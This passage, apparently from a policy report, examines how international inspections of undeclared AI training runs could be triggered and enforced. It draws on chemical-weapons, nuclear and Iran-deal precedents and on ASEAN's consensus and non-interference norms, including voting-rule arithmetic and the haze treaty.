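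The government that requests an inspection bears the burden alone, while every member shares the benefit. It has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy. The host may clean up before the inspectors arrive, and if they find nothing, their report would help a guilty state. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers charging it for the visit.

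Habit also makes the first request for a challenge inspection harder. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes how the Council decided nearly everything by consensus for its first 15 years and postponed whatever it could not agree on. OPCW officials treated many failures, such as late declarations and missing laws, as administrative problems and offered help. This was sensible, since many governments had underestimated the paperwork, but it gave members no practice in confronting a deliberate violator. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, urged members to set a precedent for challenge inspections.

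New START avoided this difficulty by letting each side make up to 18 inspections a year without stating a suspicion. An AI agreement could do the same, and a government could use one of its routine visits to check a site it was worried about. But such a quota covers only declared sites, so a government that suspected a hidden data centre would still have to make an accusation.

### When the inspectorate makes the demand

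The IAEA can ask for a *special inspection* if it thinks the information a state has given it is inadequate, even if no one has accused the state of a breach. Its standard agreement requires the state's consent to the extra access, but the agency's board can call on the state to act without delay.

In 1992, Romania's new government invited a special inspection to clear up what Nicolae Ceaușescu's government had done before it fell. Inspectors confirmed that Ceaușescu's government had secretly separated a tiny quantity of plutonium. The board informed the Security Council, and Romania suffered no penalty.

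In 1992, samples that the International Atomic Energy Agency took at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites that might explain the difference. The agency demanded access in February 1993 with its board's support, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

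North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal postponed the special inspection until much later, and it never happened. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The demand for access helped bring about the freeze, which lasted about eight years, but only because the United States was willing to bargain. The two cases suggest that states accept special inspections mainly when they have already decided to be open.

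### Naming those responsible

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention report facts and say how much access the host gave them. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides whether there was a breach. In Syria, OPCW teams could for years confirm that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits, including the Syrian government, but it ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in November 2017.

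Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW's full membership, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106. FDD (2021), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Russia, concluded that this voting rule had let Moscow delay the organisation's work but not stop it.

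The new team reported in April 2020, in its first finding, that it had reasonable grounds to believe Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

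Syria kept weapons hidden after joining the convention. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, nearly thirteen years after Syria joined and well after Bashar al-Assad had fallen. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported in January that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW could investigate the attacks using samples and witnesses, but it needed a cooperative government to find the stockpile. A secret training run would be similarly hard to find, since it need not harm anyone or leave evidence outside the building.

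It could also be unclear who is responsible for a breach. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2020) points out that blame for chemical attacks has become harder to assign because recent ones took place in civil wars, with armed groups on several sides. An undeclared run in a rented data centre might have been carried out by the host state, the operator or a foreign customer. An AI agreement should therefore make the host state answerable for everything on its territory and let it pursue the operator or customer.

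### Whether a finding would come soon enough

Suppose the 29-day run on 100,000 chips is undeclared, and monitors notice it on day 5 and demand access at once. Under chemical weapons rules, inspectors would be on site by about day 10. Under test-ban rules, they would be in the country by day 11. Under the Iran deal, the last deadline would fall on day 29, as the run finished. With a million chips, the run would take only three days, and inspectors would arrive too late under all three sets of rules.

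American officials defended the 24 days on the ground that traces of uranium would stay in a building however well Iran cleaned it. Deleted files offer no such safeguard, so an AI agreement should oblige the host to preserve its records from the hour a request arrives and to pause the disputed work until inspectors have seen it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a six-day pause for an innocent site would cost

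100,000 × $2 × 24 × 6 ≈ $29 million.

A treaty fund could compensate the host for losses from the pause, but no payment would satisfy an army that had to stop work in a crisis. A host might accept the pause more readily if it applied only to chips working together on large runs and allowed customer services to continue.

Deadlines also work only if governments are willing to keep to them. The Iran deal had a separate procedure for alleged breaches, with a fixed number of days for each step. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 14 January 2020, and that by 4 February the parties had extended the discussions indefinitely.

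The value of a late finding depends on what the state promised. If it promised to test models before release, inspectors who arrive after training may still be able to stop the release. If it promised not to train such models, a late finding can only lead to punishment, which deters the next attempt if it is severe enough.

### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how large a jump in computing would have to be to set off their proposed automatic inspections, and the arithmetic of false alarms makes that a difficult choice. Take 1,000 data centres that monitors check every month, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks:

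1,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120 false alarms a year.

If cheating occurs at one site a year, 120 of the 121 inspections would find nothing. Governments would soon stop taking the alarms seriously or stop paying for the inspections.

Each alarm could instead trigger an automatic request for records, which the host would have 48 hours to answer. Inspectors would visit only if the reply failed to explain the anomaly. If good records cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms, six would remain, and inspectors would make about seven visits a year to find one violation. That rate is tolerable, provided a violator can't produce equally convincing records.

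Host states would learn what triggers an inspection. A dishonest state could then keep its extra computing just below the limit, or set off false alarms to exhaust the inspectors, so some visits should still be random. The agreement would also need a way to cancel absurd inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which requires a three-quarters vote of its Executive Council to stop an inspection, would work without letting the accused state's allies easily block one.

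An automatic trigger for inspections means no state has to make an accusation, but the suspected state can still refuse to be inspected. North Korea refused in 1993, even though the IAEA had based its demand largely on its own measurements.

### What a violator could lose

Publishing the finding is the mildest consequence and needs the least agreement among states. It would hurt a company that sells its models abroad more than a military laboratory. Treaty members can also suspend a violator's rights, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with Syria. Under the test-ban treaty, members may recommend joint measures against a violator and bring the case to the UN, but only the Security Council can make sanctions binding on all states. The responses in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues range from sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips to disrupting a forbidden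 project, which could include sabotage or force.

Cutting off chips looks like the strongest peaceful penalty because so few companies make them. A supplier's government can do it within days and without a vote in any international body. But the violator keeps the chips it already has. With 500,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every six days:

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 500,000 ≈ 6 days.

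A chip embargo would slow a suspected state's growth in computing power over the following years, but it would not stop the project under suspicion. It would work best against states that import all their chips. It would be less effective against China, which is building its own supply and is already subject to American export controls, and against the United States, which controls much of the supply.

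States should agree on penalties in advance. Masterson recommended that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention write down which rights a violator could lose. For AI, supplier states could promise to suspend chip deliveries after a formal finding of a breach, and not to use claims of a breach as an excuse for ordinary trade restrictions. China would probably demand the second promise before it trusted the first.

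### How a patron protects a violator

Russia protected Assad's government by using its veto in the Security Council, lobbying OPCW members before votes, and attacking the inspectors' honesty. In 2025, according to the UN's *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Russia's representative was still accusing OPCW staff of forgery over an attack in Douma, Syria. A patron or any other big contributor can also withhold money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reported in October 2026 that late payments, particularly by the United States, might force the OPCW to cut back its work in Syria.

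A suspected breach is even harder to deal with when the suspect is a great power. In November the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Even if the finding were clear, Russia could veto action by the UN Security Council. When Russia and the United States were both about to miss the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, OPCW members spent over a year negotiating a way to let them continue the destruction past the deadline. UNIDIR's study calls the result a success and notes that the decision mentioned "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble.

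Agreements between two states have no neutral votes. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission overseeing New START decided by consensus and that Russia stopped attending. An AI council made up of the United States and China would have the same weakness, because either state could block a finding against itself and the other's only response would be to stop complying too.

The Iran deal shows how voting rules can prevent a patron from blocking inspections of a state it protects. The deal's Joint Commission normally decided by consensus, according to the rules published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, but five votes were enough to settle a dispute over access. NIAC, a group that supported the deal, points out in *Verification Under the Iran Deal* that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held five of the eight seats, so Iran, Russia and China together could not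 stop them. But the majority needed all five, and when the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans were one vote short.

The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a party reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China declared the move invalid, so Iran still had two large trading partners that did not recognise the sanctions. A similar rule for AI could make chip deliveries stop after a finding of a breach until members voted to resume them. An ally of the accused state could not veto this penalty, but it could still undermine it by selling that state its own chips.

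## How consensus and non-interference norms obstruct verification

ASEAN's norms of consensus and non-interference usually let a member state suspected of a breach block action against itself, so it may not need a powerful ally to protect it. Several other regional bodies have similar rules, though not all are as strict.

### What the charters allow

The ASEAN Charter, in force since December 2008, lists non-interference in members' internal affairs among its principles in Article 2. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic way to reach decisions. If members can't agree, their leaders may choose another method at a summit. Serious breaches also go to the leaders, who normally decide by consensus too, so a government accused of a breach takes part in deciding its own case.

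Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it does not restrict what member states agree with each other. It also makes an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council. The Council used its enforcement powers in 1991 to make Iraq accept weapons inspectors, but this would not work against a state with a veto.

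Article 4 of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, forbids any member to interfere in another's internal affairs, but gives the Union itself a right to intervene in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. If the Union's Assembly of leaders cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority. African governments accepted this exception to non-interference partly because outsiders had stood by while about 800,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

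African Union leaders have been reluctant to use the Union's right to intervene in member states. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi, whose government threatened to fight it, and the following month the leaders declined to send it. The right covers only war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, so African states would need a new agreement to inspect an undeclared training run.

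The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran, also combines non-interference with a rule that any member can block a decision. Its charter makes an exception for decisions to suspend or expel a member, which that member cannot block. At Tianjin in September 2025, the organisation's leaders stressed every country's equal right to develop and use AI. At Rio de Janeiro that July, BRICS had similarly called for AI governance centred on the UN and for respect for digital sovereignty. Neither group offered access to foreign inspectors. A cap on training would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI unless it also bound the leading countries.

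(Arms control treaties also use "non-interference" for a promise not to obstruct another state's satellites, which helps verification.)

### Why governments want these protections

Thailand is the only one of ASEAN's eleven members that was never a colony. When five states founded the association in 1967, Indonesia had just ended an armed campaign against the creation of Malaysia, and several governments were fighting foreign-backed communist rebels. All five therefore placed a high value on a promise not to interfere in each other's affairs.

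The non-interference norm also protects whoever is in power. ASEAN includes an absolute monarchy, one-party states and democracies, and many of these governments worry that foreign scrutiny would help their opponents at home. The people of a country may gain nothing from this protection. Indonesia occupied East Timor from 1975 to 1999, and its ASEAN partners treated the occupation as an internal Indonesian matter for most of that time. Timor-Leste, now independent, has since joined ASEAN and can claim the same protection.

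AI adds a newer worry about dependence. After Japanese and ASEAN ministers met in January 2026, Japan's communications minister said many countries wanted AI in their own languages and feared relying too heavily on foreign systems. The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* links this to a regional interest in "sovereign AI", which a country develops and operates according to its own interests and values. A government with that aim could see an American or Chinese inspector in its main data centre as another form of dependence.

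Rich countries use similar arguments. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said at a conference in Singapore in October that new cybersecurity problems could not be turned over to international institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

### Whether an inspection is interference

Two court rulings suggest that an inspection under a treaty is not interference in the legal sense. The first arose from French decrees of 1921 that gave French nationality to many people born in Tunis and Morocco, including some whom Britain regarded as its subjects. France said that nationality was a purely domestic matter. The Permanent Court of International Justice's 1923 *Nationality Decrees* opinion said that whether a matter is purely domestic is "an essentially relative question", which depends on how international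 relations develop. Nationality was in principle for each state to decide, but a state can limit its own freedom by treaty. France and Britain had treaties that bore on the dispute, so it was not purely domestic.

The second ruling came from the court's successor, the International Court of Justice, in 1986. Nicaragua had complained about American support for the Contras, an armed movement trying to overthrow its government. The court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion to influence a choice that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system. Arming the Contras met this test. The court also said that only rules that a state has accepted can limit its armaments.

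Suppose Malaysia signs a treaty to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and to admit inspectors. Before it signs, the size of training runs on its territory is its own business. Afterwards, under the 1923 reasoning, their size is a matter between Malaysia and the other parties, at least within the scope of the treaty. An inspector who comes to count chips is not coercing Malaysia, because it agreed to the visit. If she also demands to know how the government uses AI to watch its critics, she is asking for more than the treaty covers, and Malaysia can fairly object. Southeast Asian governments have applied this distinction for decades by admitting IAEA nuclear inspectors.

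The legal argument depends on consent, which a powerful state may be able to pressure a weak one into giving. The law offers little protection against this. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the court did not regard the United States' 90 per cent cut to Nicaragua's sugar quota, or its later full trade embargo, as a breach of the non-intervention principle. The law of treaties has a similar gap. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic and political pressure as well, but got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

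The United States could tell a government that its data centres would receive no more advanced chips unless it admitted inspectors. The government might quickly sign, and a court would probably treat its consent as valid. The political objection that such consent is coerced should not rule out every bargain, since states attach conditions to trade all the time. The objection is most persuasive when the stronger state threatens to take away something the weaker one already relies on, or demands inspections that it would refuse at home. Both would be true if the United States threatened to cut off Malaysia's chips to gain access to its data centres while keeping its own closed to inspectors.

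In ASEAN's daily diplomacy, "interference" covers much more than coercion. Ministers have often treated public criticism of another member as a breach of good manners, and a request to explain an unusual power reading could be taken the same way. Even if the 1923 opinion settled the legal argument in favor of such a request, there might be no minister willing to make it.

### Three places where a check can stop

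The norms can defeat verification before any inspector has a job. To give an ASEAN body power to inspect data centres, every member would have to accept the proposal, or at least not object. If each of the eleven governments were 95 per cent likely to accept and they decided independently, the chance of agreement would be

0.95^11 ≈ 57 per cent.

If eleven governments decided independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be only 31 per cent. In practice, governments bargain and copy each other. Officials therefore usually remove whatever anyone dislikes until nobody objects, so an outright veto is less common. An inspection power would be among the first provisions removed.

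Even with a mandate, someone has to start an inspection. States have been unwilling to accuse each other under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its rules favour the accuser, and ASEAN governments would also have to break their habit of not complaining in public. If the inspection needs fresh approval by consensus, the probabilities above no longer matter, because the suspected state can block it and has an obvious reason to do so.

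States that decide by consensus may still fail to agree on what to publish after an inspection. In July 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years. The Philippines and Vietnam wanted it to mention their disputes with China in the South China Sea, but Cambodia, which held the chair and had close ties with Beijing, refused. The ministers all knew about the disputes but could not agree on a text about them. ASEAN would probably have the same difficulty publishing a finding that a Chinese customer had hidden a training run in Southeast Asia.

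Non-interference has limits. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, ASEAN's leaders agreed a five-point plan with the army's chief that included an end to the violence. They excluded him from their October summit that year because he had not carried out the plan. The exclusion did not secure compliance. At their October 2025 summit, the leaders were still issuing a decision on how to implement the plan (Centre for International Law, *ASEAN News Update*, 2025).

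### ASEAN's agreements on AI

The published terms of ASEAN's AI agreements do not overcome the first of these obstacles, since they give no one a mandate to inspect a frontier model or a data centre.

| Agreement | Date | Status | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Voluntary | Nothing; companies assess themselves |
| Expanded guide for generative AI | January 2025 | Voluntary | Nothing; it recommends testing and incident reports |
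| Declaration creating ASEAN AI SAFE | 26 October 2025 | Voluntary | Only what members choose to share |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed 14 November 2026 | Binding | Whether members keep its digital trade rules; AI programmes are still to come |
| Declaration on AI for small firms | 15 November 2026 | Voluntary | Reports on an action plan |
| AI safety partnership with Japan | Announced 17 November 2026 | Terms apparently unpublished | Nothing known |

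The 2024 guide is advice for organisations that develop or use AI commercially. It sets out seven principles, such as transparency, safety and accountability, and includes a template for companies to assess their own risks. It does not cover military uses. The 2025 guide extends this advice to generative AI, which produces text or images, and covers third-party testing and incident reporting. A government could build on either guide when writing its own law, but the guides give it little means of checking a model in a neighbouring country that it suspects is dangerous.

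The October 2025 declaration went further by creating an institution, a voluntary safety network called ASEAN AI SAFE. The text opens with the members' shared interest in AI's potential and in reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty, and lists its functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines, and helping to develop national and regional safeguards. The network supports two existing groups of officials, who handle digital policy and AI governance. Civil society organisations, universities and companies may take part, which might at least bring in people willing to ask difficult questions.

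The declaration left the operating rules and funding to ministers and asked Malaysia, which had proposed the network, to prepare a plan. Malaysia had already done a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), and it offered to host a permanent secretariat. By January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) confirmed Kuala Lumpur as the site. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, promised a formal launch in 2026, but it does not seem to have taken place by early December.

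Fourteen months is not slow for a regional organisation, and a network that shares test methods could later help inspectors. Malaysia also announced a national AI safety institute in July 2026, whose duties include safety assessments and red teaming (*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). But the network is voluntary and gives other members no right to see the institute's results.

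The Manila summit of November 2026 produced ASEAN's first binding agreement that deals with AI. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) says the Digital Economy Framework Agreement covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and should take effect 180 days after signing. That would be 13 May 2027, a little later than the "early 2027" given in Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026).

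A binding agreement can still contain non-binding parts. Before the signing, JETRO (2026), the Japanese trade promotion agency, expected the AI provisions to centre on building skills and sharing good practice, partly because most members have no AI rules of their own to harmonise. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, similarly said in September that AI agreements within ASEAN usually come under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, and that members would negotiate specific programmes once the pact was in effect (SunStar, *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing*, 2026).

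One of the pact's firmer rules might obstruct auditors. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reported that, according to Singapore's trade ministry, the pact would cover the protection of source code. Rules of this kind normally stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their code. JETRO expected an exception for national security that governments could invoke without dispute. A host state might use that exception to examine a model, or decline to use it and tell foreign inspectors that the pact prevented it from helping. It is also unclear whether a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, would count as source code. A later inspection agreement should settle both points explicitly.

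The ASEAN leaders' summit declaration on AI was about small businesses. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* describes voluntary frameworks under each country's own laws and an action plan for which the Philippines will coordinate progress reports. Members may assess whether small firms are ready to use AI, using voluntary methods, but the declaration doesn't provide for assessing whether the models are safe enough to sell to those firms.

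Japan may push cooperation somewhat further. ASEAN-Japan commitments published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications call for safe AI with meaningful human oversight and promise to respect ASEAN's independence. On the last day of the Manila summit, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to deal with new vulnerabilities from AI, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*, a digest compiled partly by AI. Without published terms, it is impossible to tell whether the partners will test models together or mostly hold training courses.

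Singapore already wants more than this. It signed the Call for Control and in September proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that its foreign minister raised the possibility of a new international institution. Another minister, Tan Kiat How, said in The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) that countries can agree on evaluations, safeguards and incident reports without regulating AI identically. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reported in June that its announced priorities for the region are wider use of AI and easier data flows. The chair controls the agenda but cannot outvote other members, which may be why Singapore took its more ambitious plan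 to the UN.

### What happened with the haze

ASEAN's treaty on smoke pollution is the best regional evidence of what happens when monitoring works but there is no effective access to the sites. Fires on Indonesian farms, plantations and peatland regularly send smoke over Malaysia and Singapore. After disastrous fires in 1997 and 1998, ASEAN's members signed the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in June 2002. It took effect in November 2003, after six members had ratified it. Indonesia, where most of the fires were, completed its ratification only in January 2015.

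Fires were easier to detect than to attribute. A regional meteorological centre in Singapore, founded in 1993, uses satellites to find hot spots where land may be burning and forecasts where the smoke will go. It didn't need Indonesia's permission to do this. But the centre can't tell from a hot spot who lit the fire or who controls the land.

That required maps of the land that governments had leased to plantation companies. In October 2013 ASEAN's leaders adopted a monitoring system, developed by Singapore, to match such maps with satellite images. Indonesia and Malaysia cited legal obstacles to publishing their maps, and the countries agreed to share them only between governments. Companies could then dispute the maps that outside researchers used as out of date.

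The treaty also lets the state with the fires control access, since Article 12 requires that state's consent for foreign help. In September 2015 Indonesia turned down Singapore's offers, and it accepted foreign help only in October, when the fires were out of control. About 2.6 million hectares burned that year, and the World Bank put Indonesia's losses at $16 billion. The treaty has no penalties, and members are supposed to settle disputes by consultation or negotiation.

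Singapore tried to enforce the rules by itself. A 2014 law allows fines of up to 100,000 Singapore dollars a day, capped at 2 million, for companies that cause haze there, even if the fires are abroad. In 2016 Singapore obtained a court warrant for a director of an Indonesian company who had missed an interview with investigators. Indonesia's government protested. The investigators could question him if he returned to Singapore, but they could not inspect his company's land in Indonesia.

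A data centre would present the same sequence of problems. Satellites could find the building, and perhaps a power company would report how much electricity it uses. An inspector would need the customer list to learn who was using the chips, but that list, like the plantation maps, is commercially sensitive and under the host's control. She would then need to enter the site, and somebody would have to act on what she found. AI is harder in one respect, because smoke gives people in neighbouring countries a reason to complain, while a secret training run gives them none until something goes wrong.

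Delay would also cost more. Indonesia took more than twelve years to ratify the haze treaty, and peat burns in much the same way as it did in 2002. If the computing needed for a given AI ability halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, then after twelve years a run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink to

10^26 ÷ 2^12 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is about 700 chip-days, or 100 chips running for a week. A threshold agreed at signing would be useless by the time the last important state joined.

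### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus can draw a different lesson from the haze treaty. By 2010 all nine other members had ratified it, but this did little for the forests of Sumatra and Borneo because Indonesia had not. A majority could have adopted much stricter rules in 2002 without achieving more. On this view, an agreement that the most important state helped to write is better than a strict one that it ignores, and governments are more likely to keep promises they made freely. They can also argue that states have less reason to stay away from negotiations when they cannot be outvoted.

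There is some evidence that assurances about sovereignty can make states more willing to discuss testing. In September 2026, officials from all eleven ASEAN members joined Chinese regulators at a meeting on AI in Nanning. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026) reports that Vietnam proposed closer work on research, testing and safety assessment, on the basis of equality and respect for each country's sovereignty and laws. Vietnam might not have raised testing without that assurance.

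Abram and Antonia Chayes made a general version of this defence in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states mostly keep their treaties and that failures more often come from unclear wording or lack of capacity than from a decision to cheat, so patient discussion and technical help do more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered the following year that states may comply well because their treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

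That objection closely fits ASEAN's AI agreements. Every member can comply with AI SAFE by doing nothing, so full compliance would be no evidence that consensus works. Indonesia's record on haze is mixed. It eventually ratified the ASEAN haze agreement and later reduced its fires, but largely through its own peatland policies and with help from wetter weather.

Majority rule also has a poor record of getting inspectors access. North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA's board supported. The vote to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria did not reveal Assad's hidden stockpile, but it did produce a public finding, which a consensus rule would have prevented. The case for consensus is therefore convincing when states are deciding whether to join an agreement, because a state that dislikes the terms can stay out. It is much weaker once a state has joined and come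 under suspicion, because requiring its consent to each further step then protects only that state.

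## How consensus and non-interference norms can be adapted

Three decades ago, ASEAN's governments agreed that a suspected state cannot veto a nuclear weapons inspection. Other regional groups have loosened consensus or non-interference in different ways. These norms can block a check at three points: granting the mandate to inspect, triggering a particular inspection, and agreeing on the finding. None of the five arrangements below overcomes the norms at all three points.

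| Arrangement | Gets past | Leaves | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian nuclear treaty | Trigger and most of the finding | Mandate | No known request for inspectors |
| ASEAN minus X | Mandate | Trigger and finding | In use for trade and aviation |
| ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office | Trigger | Mandate and part of the finding | Visits every year |
| African Peer Review Mechanism | Mandate and finding | Trigger | In use, with long delays |
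| Moscow Mechanism | Trigger and finding | Mandate, and entry to the country | 17 uses |

### Consent given in advance

Ten Southeast Asian governments signed the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in Bangkok in December 1995. They promised not to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons and not to let anyone else station them on their territory.

The Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* includes an annex on fact-finding missions. A state that doubts another's compliance writes to the treaty's Executive Committee, where every party has one vote, and gives the place, its reasons and the rule at issue. The Committee has three weeks to check that the request is complete and not frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in this decision. If the request passes, the Committee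 sends it to the host with a proposed mission date at most three weeks away and appoints three inspectors from the IAEA, none a citizen of either state. The host must give them prompt and unimpeded access, though it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

If the Committee can't reach consensus, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. It uses the same rule to decide whether the inspectors' report shows a breach, but the annex doesn't bar the accused state from that vote. If a state in breach does nothing about it, the parties' foreign ministers can take the matter to the IAEA or, in dangerous cases, the United Nations. If a host refuses to admit the inspectors, the accusing state can only ask for a meeting of the ministers.

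An AI treaty could copy this voting rule without changing the ASEAN Charter, because Article 20 leaves the rules in ASEAN's other legal instruments as they are.

However, no state seems to have used the procedure. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *CBMs in Southeast Asia*, says that no ASEAN member had invoked the treaty's compliance provisions. The obvious occasion was Myanmar, which decided in 2007 to buy a research reactor from Russia and later came under suspicion over its nuclear plans, but nobody used the treaty to ask it for an explanation. The parties must also report any "significant event" affecting the treaty, and none had done so. The latest events in Fitzpatrick's account date from 2011, but ASEAN's more recent description, *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, mentions no mission either.

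This is partly because the accuser has to act alone, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The duty to report is also too vague, since each government can decide for itself what counts as significant. An AI treaty should set a numerical threshold for reporting, such as a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

The treaty's history also suggests that inspections are easier to negotiate before states have the capability to be inspected. Fitzpatrick points out that agreement was fairly easy in 1995 because no party had, or was suspected of having, a nuclear weapons programme. Most ASEAN members are in a similar position today, with no company able to train a frontier model, so they would give up little by accepting inspections now.

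Adapting these norms to frontier AI would require much shorter deadlines. Three weeks for the Committee and three for the visit add up to 42 days, but the forbidden run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example took 29.

### A vote among eleven governments

Timor-Leste joined the treaty on 25 October 2025, according to Tatoli's *Minister Bendito attends meeting of the SEANWFZ Commission* (2026). The treaty now has the same eleven members as ASEAN. If all eleven could vote on an inspection, three possible rules would work as follows.

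| Rule | What lets the inspection go ahead | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | 1 objection |
| Two-thirds must approve | 8 votes in favour | 4 votes against |
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters object | 3 members who decline to object | 9 votes to stop it |

The third rule resembles the one for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Without the accuser and the accused, nine governments remain. Six must then approve under the two-thirds rule, or seven must object under the reversed rule. Suppose that each of the nine has a 60 per cent chance of supporting an inspection and that they decide independently. The chance that at least *m* of them support it is the sum, for *k* from *m* to 9, of

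C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* governments out of nine. The inspection's chances under the three rules are:

- consensus, all nine: 1 per cent
- two-thirds, at least six: 48 per cent
- reversed rule, at least three: 97 per cent

Real governments influence each other, so these figures only show how much the rule matters. A great power with influence over four of the nine could defeat a request under the two-thirds rule, but it would need seven under the reversed rule.

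The rules also treat abstentions differently. Suppose four governments vote for an inspection, two vote against and three abstain. On the usual reading of "present and voting", the request passes, because four is two-thirds of the six votes cast. It would fail if the treaty required two-thirds of all governments entitled to vote. Under the reversed rule, ministers who dislike criticising a neighbour in public can let an inspection proceed by saying nothing. That makes it the best of the three rules for ASEAN, though probably the hardest to get all eleven members to agree to.

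Negotiators would have to word the voting rule carefully. If it required three-quarters of all eleven members to object but barred the accuser and the accused from voting, all nine remaining members would have to object to block even an absurd request.

### Going ahead without everyone

The ASEAN Charter also lets some members start before the rest, under a formula officials call "ASEAN minus X". Article 21 allows this for carrying out economic commitments, but only if members agree by consensus to use the formula. A reluctant government can therefore stay out without stopping the others, but it can still object to the formula being used.

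ASEAN has used this approach mostly for trade in services and for aviation. Its air travel agreements of 2009 and 2010 took effect among the states that had ratified them, and the last of the ten members joined in 2016.

Security treaties have reached a similar result more simply, by taking effect before every member state has ratified. The nuclear treaty needed seven ratifications. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Thailand* records that the treaty was in force in 1997 with nine, and that the Philippines had signed but not ratified. The Philippines ratified in 2001. ASEAN's counter-terrorism convention took effect in 2011 with six ratifications, and all ten members had ratified it by 2013.

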